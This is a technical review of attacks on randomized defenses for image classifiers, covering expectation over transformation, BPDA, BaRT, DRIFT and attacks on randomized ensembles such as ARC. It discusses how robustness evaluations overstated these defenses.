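In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense with expectation over transformation. Against Inception-v3, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, the attack produced the chosen wrong label on 100 percent of images and reduced accuracy to 0.0 percent. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, so the perturbations must have worked on nearly all the resizing and padding patterns at once, which Xie and colleagues had thought impossible.

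Athalye and colleagues blame overfitting for the failure of the earlier attack. But their own attack also used the full perturbation budget, which the earlier one did not, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of overfitting from that of perturbation size. The earlier attack did overfit, since it worked better on patterns it had seen than on new ones, and its small perturbations probably made this worse.

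### Does the number of patterns matter?

Averaging over all 12,528 patterns at each of 1,000 steps would take about 12.5 million gradients per image. The single-draw attack of Gao and colleagues needed 200, so it sampled at most 1.6 percent of the patterns.

How hard a randomized defense is to attack depends on how much the gradient varies between draws, not on the number of possible patterns. A defense that brightened the whole image by a random amount between 0 and 0.001 could have millions of settings with practically the same gradient, and could be easier to attack than a defense with only two settings whose gradients pointed in opposite directions.

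Resizing and padding is much closer to the first case, although the linear classifier above suggests the second. When a linear classifier's neighbouring weights are unrelated, moving the image by one pixel gives an unrelated gradient. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so much of the gradient moves with the image. The match isn't perfect because these networks skip positions in some layers, which may be why the smallest perturbations stopped working after a one-pixel move. The shared part of the gradient was still large enough for an attack to find in a few hundred steps.

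Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, combined EOT with BPDA against resizing and padding and against random cropping, on 100 ImageNet images. Accuracy fell below 20 percent after 20 steps, and after 50 steps the attack produced the chosen wrong label every time. Increasing the number of draws per step from 2 to 40 made little difference to the success rate but led to smaller perturbations.

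### Cropping and quilting

Another of the ICLR 2018 papers relied on randomness and broken gradients together. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five ways of altering an image before classification, three of them random:

- **Cropping** takes 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224-by-224 image, enlarges each one, and averages the network's predictions.
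- **Total variance minimization** keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that agrees with them.
- **Quilting** rebuilds the image from 5-by-5 patches of clean photographs. For each patch of the input it finds the 10 most similar patches in a database of a million and picks one at random.

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be both random and non-differentiable. Median filtering, for example, is weak because an attacker can differentiate through it. Their last two methods meet both conditions, and they concluded that randomness was particularly crucial.

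Their experiments support that conclusion only weakly. The attackers either did not know about the transformation or had no access to the retrained network, so none of them tried to attack the randomness. Quilting's best result, stopping 80 to 90 percent of attacks, came from a deterministic version that always used the single nearest patch.

Athalye and colleagues broke cropping with EOT alone. For quilting and total variance minimization they needed both remedies. In each step the attacker runs the real transformation $q_\theta$ several times, computes the network's gradient at each rebuilt image, and applies the average to the original image as if the rebuilding had changed nothing:

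$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=q_{\theta_j}(x)}.$$

The sum is the EOT part, and leaving out the derivative of $q_\theta$ is the BPDA part. Leaving it out is a reasonable approximation because the rebuilt image resembles the original. The attack produced the chosen wrong label on 100 percent of images and cut accuracy to zero. Its budget is uncertain because the paper's text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per colour value, about 13 colour steps, while the summary table gives 0.005. The replication by Gao and colleagues used 0.05, which is generous. A footnote adds that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not know the exact quilting process.

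Two years later, Qiu and colleagues tried the combination again, compressing the image with a non-differentiable variant of JPEG and then applying random resizing and padding. Under their version of BPDA with EOT, accuracy stayed at 54 percent and the attacker got the chosen label on 9 percent of images. But when the attacker ignored the compression, averaged over the resizing alone, and kept trying candidates until one survived compression, the success rate was 70 percent after 50 rounds and 89 percent after 10,000. The 10,000 rounds took just under 20 hours, which Qiu and colleagues considered impractical. Athalye and colleagues do not count extra computation as robustness, so by their standard the defense had failed.

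A faster attack was probably available. Qiu and colleagues argue that BPDA fails because the output of the whole pipeline differs too much from its input, but resizing and padding is differentiable, so an attacker only has to replace the compression with a differentiable approximation.

### Turning the defense into an attack

Several of the defense's inventors soon used random resizing and padding in an attack. They wanted adversarial examples made on one network to transfer better, meaning that they would also fool another network that the attacker cannot see. Iterative attacks usually transfer badly because they overfit to the network they were made on. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, treated this overfitting as a problem of too little training data. At each step, with a set probability, their attack randomly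 resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient.

Images made on Inception-v3 with the plain iterative attack and a limit of 15 colour steps fooled a related network, Inception-v4, 14.8 percent of the time. Adding random resizing to the attack raised that to 35.5 percent. Adding momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step, raised it to 63.9 percent. The success rate on Inception-v3 stayed at 99.9 percent.

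They also reproduced the three best defenses from the 2017 competition, including their own. An attack with momentum, computed on eight networks together, fooled their defense 45.7 percent of the time, and adding random resizing to the attack raised this to 69.8 percent. One of the eight networks was the one their defense used, and without the defense's random layers, either attack fooled it more than 90 percent of the time. The random layers therefore still blocked some attacks, but far fewer when the attack was computed using similar transformations. Random resizing also raised the attack's success rate against the third-placed entry, which used a different series of transformations, from 46.6 to 64.4 percent.

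Xie and colleagues distinguish their method from EOT because it does not average over the randomness at each step. In practice the difference is small, since taking many steps with one random draw each also averages over the randomness. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) describes the method as optimizing the expected loss over transformed inputs. It also finds that random resizing makes adversarial examples transfer less well when the attacker crafts them on an adversarially robust network, a limit that earlier work had missed.

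## Does a larger and more varied set of random transformations hold up?

Random resizing and padding has 12,528 patterns, but they all change the image in much the same way, so a few hundred gradients were enough to defeat it. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) introduced BaRT, a defense that mixes very different kinds of transformations, and reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work under attack on ImageNet. In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues showed that the kind of attack used to get this figure relied on poor gradients. They then cut the accuracy of a carefully tuned version of BaRT to 6 percent on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

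### What BaRT does to an image

BaRT has 25 transformations in ten groups, which Mucsányi and colleagues list as colour precision reduction, JPEG compression, swirling, noise, changes to the image's frequency components, zooming, colour-space changes, contrast, greyscale and denoising. For each query, the defense picks $k$ transformations at random and applies them in a random order, with random settings for each, such as the JPEG quality or the strength of the swirl. A ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way then classifies the result. Training on the transformations improves accuracy but weakens the protection, as a later section explains.

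Choosing $k$ of $n$ transformations in order gives $n!/(n-k)!$ possible sequences. For $n=25$ and $k=10$ that is about 12 trillion, not counting the transformations' random settings.

NVIDIA's post on the project, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, gives these ImageNet results. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

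| Model | Clean images (top-1) | Under attack (top-1) | Under attack (top-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% | 57% |

The factor of 24 is BaRT's 36 percent divided by the adversarially trained network's 1.5 percent. That network is a weak baseline because adversarial training scaled badly to ImageNet at the time. BaRT also lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

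Raff and colleagues used both standard remedies for obfuscated gradients. They ran projected gradient descent with up to 40 random draws per step, and they used BPDA because some transformations have no useful derivative. For BPDA, they trained a small network to imitate each transformation, given the image, the coordinates of each pixel, and the transformation's random settings, and computed gradients through that network. This attack defeated every transformation used alone, and earlier researchers had already broken combinations of up to three. When ten were combined, the attack never produced the particular wrong label the attacker wanted. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the evaluation did not include query-only attacks, which a later section covers.

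The attacks took almost a year of computing time on an NVIDIA DGX, a server with several GPUs. NVIDIA counts this in the defense's favour and compares it with cryptography, where breaking a cipher is possible in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. The comparison is weak because a better attack could take much less time than the one used here.

### Learned imitations gave poor gradients

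The original code and trained weights were not public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT with advice from its inventors. They trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ten transformations per image. Their attack took 40 steps with EOT at a budget of 16/255. They changed only how it computed gradients through the transformations. They also tested a version of BaRT restricted to differentiable transformations.

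| Gradients through the transformations | Full BaRT | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Learned imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where they exist, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

"Identity" means that the attack passes the gradient back as if the transformation had left the image unchanged. This is the crudest form of BPDA, but it still did better than the trained networks. In the right-hand column every transformation has an exact gradient, so the approximations were unnecessary, and using them made the defense look more than twice as robust. Removing the non-differentiable transformations barely changed the accuracy under the best attack in the table, so they had added almost no robustness and had mainly made the defense harder to evaluate.

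Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four reasons for the failure of the imitations:

- The imitating network was too limited. Each pixel it outputs depends only on input pixels within 11 positions, while cropping can move content much further across a 224-pixel image.
- Training may have stopped at a poor approximation.
- The networks learned from untouched images, but during the attack most of them receive images that earlier transformations have already altered.
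- The attack passes the gradient back through several transformations in a row, so one bad approximation can ruin the result.

The networks' training objective probably made the second problem worse, because it rewarded matching a transformation's output, while an attacker needs its slope. Suppose a transformation leaves a value $x$ unchanged and the imitation returns $x+0.01\sin(200x)$. The output is never wrong by more than 0.01, but the slope is $1+2\cos(200x)$, which swings between $-1$ and 3 and has the wrong sign a third of the time. The imitations' errors could also be much larger. Sitawarin and colleagues report a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, which still allows a typical error of 0.1, or about 25 colour steps, more than the attacker's whole budget of 16.

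The identity is a poor approximation of a crop or a flip, but its errors do not build up in the same way, because applying the identity ten times still gives the identity. Many of BaRT's transformations also leave each part of the picture roughly where it was.

### Giving the defense its best chance

BaRT's inventors did not justify their choice of transformations and settings, so a weak result might have reflected a poor configuration. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore looked for the strongest version they could find before attacking it further. They used only differentiable transformations, so that no one would need BPDA. Where a transformation rounds a number, they replaced rounding with

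$$\lfloor x\rceil+(x-\lfloor x\rceil)^3,$$

where $\lfloor x\rceil$ is the nearest whole number. This stays close to ordinary rounding but has a nonzero slope almost everywhere. The defense itself used the smooth version, so the attacker's gradients matched the real computation.

The search started from 33 transformations in seven groups and could adjust either the strength of each one or the probability of applying it. It used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose which settings to try next. Each trial trained a network and attacked it, and one search took about two days. The final Imagenette defense applied up to 14 transformations from a list of 18, averaged the softmax probabilities over 20 random draws, and classified 89.0 percent of clean images correctly.

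Standard EOT reduced that accuracy only to 70.8 percent, even at a budget of 16/255. By the usual test, the defense looked very strong.

### A loss that treats every draw alike

Sitawarin and colleagues built their new attack by changing the loss, the backward pass and the optimizer, and chose each change with the variance of the gradient in mind.

Standard EOT averages the loss over $n$ random draws. The new attack averages the logits first and computes a single loss from the result:

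$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L\left(f(t(x;\theta_j)),y\right)\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \max_{c\neq y}\bar F_c-\bar F_y,\qquad \bar F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}f(t(x;\theta_j)).$$

The new loss is the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct score. Sitawarin and colleagues call it linear because it is the difference between two average scores as long as the same wrong label scores highest among the wrong ones.

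The benefit of the linear loss is easiest to see with two labels. If the network gives the correct label probability $p$ on one draw, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for that draw is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the score gap. The weight is therefore 0.01 when $p=0.99$ and 0.99 when $p=0.01$, so EOT with cross-entropy gives most of the weight to draws the network already misclassifies and almost none to those it still classifies correctly with high confidence. The weights also change from draw to draw, which adds variance, whereas the linear loss weights every draw equally. Sitawarin and colleagues measured gradient variance for three losses and found it highest for EOT and lowest for the linear loss.

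### Gradients through skip connections

A randomized defense resembles a very large ensemble of networks that share weights but apply different transformations. An attacker computes the perturbation on some members and needs it to work on the others. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore tried four techniques from research on transferring adversarial examples between networks, but only one helped at every setting.

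The attack relies on the skip connections in a residual network. Each block returns $x+r(x)$, where the skip connection carries the input $x$ and $r(x)$ is a correction. In one dimension, the slope of a block is $1+r'(x)$, and the attack replaces it with $1+0.5\,r'(x)$. Across many blocks, the part of the gradient that passed through three corrections shrinks to an eighth, while the part that used only skip connections keeps its full size. Gradients through skip connections carry more low-level information about the image, which tends to transfer better. When gradients agree between draws, their variance is also lower.

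### Several momentum terms

With momentum, the attack moves along a running sum of signed gradients instead of the current one alone,

$$v\leftarrow\mu v+\operatorname{sgn}(\hat g).$$

A gradient from $i$ steps ago has weight $\mu^i$ in the running sum. If the noise is independent from step to step and the mean gradient changes slowly, $\mu=0.9$ reduces the noise as much as averaging $(1+\mu)/(1-\mu)=19$ steps would, and $\mu=0.99$ as much as 199 steps. This averaging requires no additional gradients. But the sum changes direction more slowly when $\mu$ is larger, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that the best $\mu$ depended heavily on the dataset and the transformations.

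They therefore used aggregated momentum, which keeps several running sums with different values of $\mu$ and moves along their average. They used six sums, but any number from four up gave the same result.

### Which changes mattered

The table shows accuracy on the tuned Imagenette defense before adding momentum, with 10 random draws per step.

| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
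| Standard EOT | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| Cross-entropy of averaged softmax | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Linear loss of averaged logits | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| Linear loss, skip connections favoured | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% |

Adding aggregated momentum lowered accuracy to 6.3 percent. Aggregated momentum without the new loss lowered it to 23 percent, so the optimizer had the largest effect. Sitawarin and colleagues generated the adversarial examples once and then classified them in ten fresh runs, so none of these figures depends on lucky draws during the attack.

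Taking more samples did not strengthen the standard EOT attack. With 200 steps, the defended model's accuracy under EOT was 74.8, 74.5 and 76.1 percent for 5, 10 and 20 draws per step, while its accuracy under the linear-loss attack fell from 70.7 to 62.5 percent. If sampling noise had been the only obstacle, four times as many draws should have helped EOT too. More likely, the extra draws gave a better estimate of an unhelpful objective.

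The standard EOT attack picked a new sequence of transformations for every draw, whereas all the other attacks used one sequence for all the draws within a step and varied only the settings. Fixing the sequence in this way was enough to take EOT from 70.8 to 51.4 percent. Some of the gain that appears in the table to come from the new losses may therefore come from the fixed sequence.

Sitawarin and colleagues also attribute the effect of the fixed sequence to variance, since the variance of the signed gradients fell from 0.97 to 0.94. The gradients are noisy at both values. An entry that is $+1$ with probability $p$ and $-1$ otherwise has variance $1-(2p-1)^2$, so a single draw agrees with the majority sign only about 59 percent of the time at a variance of 0.97 and about 62 percent at 0.94.

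Using the same sequence of transformations for every draw in a step makes the gradients within that step vary less, but it makes their average a worse estimate of the average gradient over all sequences. Let $B$ be the variance of the gradient between sequences and $W$ the average variance within one sequence. An average of $n$ draws has variance $(B+W)/n$ if each draw has its own sequence, and $B+W/n$, which is larger, if they share one. The attack still improves when the sequence is fixed, so low variance within a step can't fully explain the improvement. Another possible reason is that each step now has a clear direction for one sequence, and the averaging over sequences happens across steps. Because the attack takes the sign at each step, every sequence then gets the same weight, and a few sequences with very large gradients cannot dominate. Nobody has tested this explanation on the defense.

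### AutoAttack missed most of the weakness

AutoAttack did worse than plain EOT even though Sitawarin and colleagues gave it 10 draws per step.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Imagenette, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

One reason is that AutoAttack stops at the model's first wrong answer, which may be a chance error if the model is randomized. AutoAttack also has a "random" mode for such models, which uses two of its attacks with 20 draws per step. On Imagenette, the model's accuracy in fresh runs was 88.6 percent against this mode, almost the same as with no attack.

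### Adding adversarial training

Sitawarin and colleagues next combined the defense with adversarial training, using their new attack to generate the training examples. They compared the resulting model with two deterministic networks, one trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues and the other with TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images.

| Model | Imagenette: clean | Imagenette: attacked | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked |
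|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.4% | 0% | 95.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |

Adversarial training hardly helped on Imagenette. It needs a strong attack to generate its training examples, and against a deterministic network ten steps are usually enough. Against the randomized defense, the new attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, but only 50 were feasible during training. After 50 steps, even the linear loss with skip connections still left accuracy at 80 percent, so the network probably trained on images that were barely adversarial.

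### What remains on CIFAR-10

The 29.9 percent on CIFAR-10 is harder to dismiss, because the ordinary network scored 0 percent at the same budget. The new attack also gained only 4 points over standard EOT there, compared with 64 on Imagenette, so gradient noise probably did not weaken standard EOT much on CIFAR-10.

Some of this remainder is therefore likely to be real robustness. The network was trained on heavily altered images and the defense averages 20 draws, so the classifier differs from the ordinary one, and the fall in clean accuracy from 95 to 81 percent confirms that the difference is large. Its expected decision boundary may well lie further from many images. The figure is still only an upper bound, since both attacks are versions of projected gradient descent and could share a weakness.

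Even if all of this robustness is real, random transformations are a worse choice than adversarial training. The deterministic network with adversarial training keeps 45 percent accuracy under attack, with similar clean accuracy and one network pass per answer instead of 20. Adding random transformations to adversarial training gave 41 percent, below both deterministic results, and the true figure may be lower because randomized models are harder to attack well.

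Variety also contributed less than BaRT's design suggests. Sitawarin and colleagues trained Imagenette defenses that each used one group of transformations, then attacked them with 200 steps and 20 draws. Noise injection alone kept 8.4 percent accuracy, lossy compression 3.6 percent and geometric changes 0.8 percent, while blurring, colour changes, edge detection and stylization kept none. The tuned mixture of 18 transformations kept 6.3 percent under a stronger attack. Mixing preserved more clean accuracy than noise alone, 89 percent against 81, but there is little sign that combining dozens of weak defenses produces a strong one.

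### BaRT's reputation after 2022

Later papers continued to list BaRT as a strong defense. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as one of the few defenses that still showed robustness against tailored attacks, and cites 29 percent on CIFAR-10. That number probably comes from Sitawarin and colleagues, who reported 29.9 percent for their tuned defense, not for the original BaRT. In 2023, Mucsányi and colleagues still called BaRT state of the art, based on its original evaluation.

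A newer test on ImageNet supports the sceptical reading. *DRIFT*, from 2025, attacked BaRT on four networks with BPDA and EOT, using the identity as the stand-in, 40 steps and 5 draws per step. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to between 5 and 11 percent under projected gradient descent and to between 0 and 9 percent under AutoAttack. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2019 because *DRIFT* describes applying the transformations at inference and mentions no retraining. Without retraining, the networks would be weaker than the original BaRT models. On ResNet-v2, clean accuracy was only 51 percent.

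### Training filters to disagree

*DRIFT* starts from a better diagnosis than BaRT did. It attributes the failure of random transformations to "gradient consensus", the tendency of different transformations to have similar gradients, so that averaging their gradients finds a direction that works for all of them. *DRIFT* trains four small filters instead of choosing transformations by hand, and picks one at random for each query. Its training loss penalizes the squared cosine similarity between the filters' gradients and also includes terms for clean accuracy and adversarial training.

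On ImageNet at 4/255, these filters kept between 48 and 57 percent accuracy under EOT with 5 draws. Without the penalties for similar gradients, they kept less than 10 percent, so the disagreement between gradients made the attack harder. Accuracy was higher under BPDA with EOT, between 54 and 64 percent. The filters are differentiable, so the attack could have used exact gradients, and this is another case where an approximation weakened it. The paper's main text nonetheless highlights the figures from this weaker attack.

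The method comes with a theorem that a perturbation made on one filter transfers poorly to the others if their gradients are nearly perpendicular. But an attacker who knows the defense would use all four filters. If the four gradients are perpendicular and have the same length, a step along their sum raises each filter's loss half as fast as a step of the same size along that filter's own gradient. With $n$ such gradients, the factor is $1/\sqrt{n}$. Disagreement between gradients can therefore force the attacker to use a larger perturbation, which would be real robustness, but with four filters the perturbation needs to be only about twice as large, as long as the loss is roughly linear.

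If the choice among the four filters is the only randomness, the attack can also compute the exact average gradient from four gradients per step, without random sampling. Five random draws take more computation and include all four filters only 23 percent of the time, so the reported attack left out at least one filter in most steps. Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, and using the exact average would probably lower it further.

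### Noise at several resolutions

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a newer defense, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, that combines random transformations with other ideas. The defense makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each, and gives the stack to one network. It then makes a prediction from each of several layers of the network. A function called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling the scores and then taking, for each label, the third-highest score across the layers.

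The defense seemed promising partly because optimizing a blank image towards a label such as "cat" produced cat-like features, as it does for networks that really are robust. AutoAttack also left it with high accuracy. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the attack in stages, at a budget of 8/255 and on 100 test images per dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
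| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, up to 100 draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plots of the loss around an image showed large spikes. Fixing the randomness removed most of them, and averaging over many draws smoothed the loss surface at large scales. Using more draws per step strengthened the attack up to about 100, with no consistent improvement after that. But the attack's largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average, so randomness was only part of the problem.

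Exact gradients beat every substitute in attacks on BaRT's transformations, but they do not always work best. CrossMax also has gradients, yet attacking a smoother version of the model worked better than following them. An evaluator therefore has to try both exact gradients and substitutes.

The first version of the evaluation had a bug. Each stage of its attack measured the perturbation budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, which allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program.

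### Random defenses in 2026

Researchers still rely on the computation that averaging requires to deter attackers. *MOAT* (2026) uses random resizing to protect vision transformers against inputs designed to make them less efficient, and argues that randomness and a non-differentiable rounding step would make an adaptive attack slow and unreliable. An attacker can address both obstacles by averaging over the resizing and replacing the rounding step with, for example, the smooth rounding function that Sitawarin and colleagues used.

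*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) is more cautious about its randomized CIFAR-10 model. It reports accuracy under AutoAttack's random mode with EOT, but says this is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. It also finds that accuracy falls steadily as projected gradient descent takes more steps, which it treats as consistent with informative gradients. Standard EOT produced the same pattern on the tuned Imagenette defense. Accuracy fell from 82 to 72 percent as the attack went from 50 to 800 steps, but a better attack reduced it to 6 percent.

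## What happens when the defense picks a model at random?

*DRIFT* picks one of four small filters for each query, and other defenses pick one of several complete networks. Averaging the gradients can fail badly against these defenses, because the average may point in a direction that fools none of the networks. This can happen even though there are so few options that the attacker can compute the average exactly, which should make averaging work better here than against any other randomized defense.

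### What the defender hides, and for how long

A randomized ensemble, also called a mixture, answers each query with one of several trained networks $f_1,\dots,f_M$, choosing $f_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. Its main attraction is speed, since each answer takes one network pass. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, say that the best deterministic ensembles need four to five times the computation of a single network.

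Hierarchical random switching makes the random choice inside the network. The defender splits the network into blocks, stores several versions of each block, and picks one version of each for every pass. Two blocks with ten versions each give 100 possible networks from 20 sets of block weights. Every version of the later block has to work with every version of the earlier one, so these 100 networks are probably less diverse than 100 networks trained separately. With dropout, an attacker can target the version of the network that has the randomness turned off, but a switching network has no such version.

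Moving-target defenses change the pool of networks over time. The *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) describes three. MTDeep combines networks with different architectures. Morphence builds its pool with data transformations and adversarial training, and returns the answer of the most confident network. The third, fMTD, makes random changes to one base model, takes a majority vote, and periodically renews the pool.

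| Defense | What the attacker does not know | How long it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized ensemble | Which network will answer | One query |
| Random switching | Which version of each block will run | One query |
| Renewed pool | The weights of the networks in use | Until the next renewal, or until the attacker obtains them |

For a renewed pool, the hidden draw $\theta$ is the pool itself, and the defender uses the same draw for many queries.

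### When one perturbation fools every network

If a single perturbation fools every network in the pool, choosing at random doesn't help. If the attacker can fool only one of two networks, always using the other is safer than choosing at random. With two networks, randomness helps only when the attacker can fool either one but not both with the same perturbation, as in the two-model example from the first section. A later section covers how often that happens and whether it can make a mixture better than the best fixed classifier.

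Researchers often check a pool's diversity by making a perturbation for one network and trying it on the others, but good results can be misleading. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, attacked five ordinary ImageNet networks on 100 images that all five classified correctly, with a Euclidean budget of 0.8. When they attacked the networks individually and kept the most damaging result, average accuracy across the five was 70.2 percent. If the attacked network was wrong almost every time, the other four were right on about 88 percent of images.

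A perturbation made for one network had little effect on the others, but a single perturbation optimized against all five together brought average accuracy down to 16.2 percent. There was usually a perturbation within the same budget that fooled most of the networks.

### How an exact average can miss

Suppose a defense picks one of two linear classifiers with equal probability, and the Euclidean budget is 1. The image is at the origin. Moving it 0.8 to the right crosses the boundary of classifier A, and moving it 0.8 upwards crosses the boundary of classifier B.

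The averaged gradient points along the diagonal. A step of length 1 in that direction moves the image $1/\sqrt{2}\approx 0.71$ to the right and 0.71 up, which is short of both boundaries, so both classifiers are still correct and the evaluator records 100 percent accuracy. A step of length 1 straight to the right fools A and lowers the expected accuracy to 50 percent. No perturbation of length 1 or less can lower it further, because the nearest point beyond both boundaries is $0.8\sqrt{2}\approx 1.13$ away.

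Running the attack for longer may not help, because a harmless perturbation can have a higher loss than one that fools a classifier. If each classifier's score changes by 1 per unit of distance, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.65 at the end of the diagonal step, where the perturbation is harmless, and 0.58 at the point where A is wrong. A better optimizer would then find the harmless perturbation more reliably. If the scores changed five times as fast, the losses would be 0.49 and 0.67, and an attack that started slightly off the diagonal would move towards one of the boundaries.

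Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, trace the problem to the substitute loss. The attacker's goal is to maximize the average zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. This loss has no useful gradient, so attacks substitute a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, and the two losses can favour different perturbations. EOT still computes the gradient of the average smooth loss correctly, but that loss is the wrong objective here.

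Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that when PGD attacks the averaged loss of linear classifiers, each step is identical to a step against a single "auxiliary" classifier. This classifier's weights are a weighted sum of the members' weights, and it need not belong to the pool. They also prove that the attack is inconsistent, meaning it can fail to find a perturbation that lowers the expected accuracy even though one exists.

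The proof of inconsistency uses two classifiers with opposite weights, $f_1(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and $f_2(x)=-w\cdot x+b$, with $b>0$. At the origin, both are correct and equally confident, so their gradients cancel. The attack never moves, even though its budget is twice the distance to either boundary. This example depends on a perfect tie, which a random start would normally break, and the attack would then move towards one of the boundaries. The theorem therefore shows that averaged PGD is not guaranteed to succeed, but experiments are needed to measure how often it fails on real networks.

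Averaging the logits instead of the losses doesn't solve the problem. Pinot and colleagues recommend it as more efficient, although Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 paper attributes the opposite preference to them. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested both versions and found little or no difference. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, this is because the gradient in both cases is a positively weighted sum of all the members' gradients, so an attacker who follows it always tries to fool every network at once.

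### Attacking one network at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack for these pools called ARC, short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers". For linear classifiers it works as follows:

1. Sort the classifiers by their probability of being picked, with the most likely one first.
2. For the next classifier, compute the distance to its boundary and the shortest direction $g$ towards it.
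3. Add enough of $g$ to the current perturbation $\delta$ that, after rescaling to length $\epsilon$, the result fools this classifier whenever its boundary is within the budget.
4. Keep the new perturbation only if it does not raise the expected accuracy of the whole pool, then return to step 2 until every classifier has had a turn.

In the two-classifier example, ARC first moves the image 1 to the right, which fools A. For B, it adds about four units upwards and rescales, giving 0.24 to the right and 0.97 upwards. This perturbation fools B but no longer fools A, so the expected accuracy stays at 50 percent, the lowest an attacker can achieve. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear classifiers, meaning that if all of them classify the image correctly and some allowed perturbation lowers the expected accuracy, ARC finds one that does.

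Neural networks are not linear, so ARC approximates each one with a linear model around the current image, moves the image toward the nearest boundary with another label, and repeats this over many steps. The proof no longer applies, but the attack still avoids the built-in tendency to compromise between networks.

### Boosted adversarial training

The main test case was boosted adversarial training (BAT), which Pinot and colleagues proposed in 2020. BAT starts with an adversarially trained network (the robust network). It then trains a companion network on adversarial examples made to fool the robust network, so that the companion classifies them correctly. Pinot and colleagues tested pairs, but they also described how to add more networks, each trained on adversarial examples made to fool the mixture so far.

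Dbouk and Shanbhag trained such pairs on four datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and ResNet-20 on the other three. For each pair, they chose the sampling probabilities that gave the best accuracy under averaged PGD, and the robust network's probability was always close to 0.9. The ensemble's accuracy is the probability that the network drawn is correct, averaged over the test images. The budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

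| Dataset | Robust network alone, PGD | Robust network alone, ARC | Ensemble, averaged PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the pair seemed 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network, but the whole gain disappeared under ARC. Four other architectures showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with measured robustness 14 to 15 points lower under ARC than under averaged PGD. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag noted that another group had independently broken BAT in 2022.

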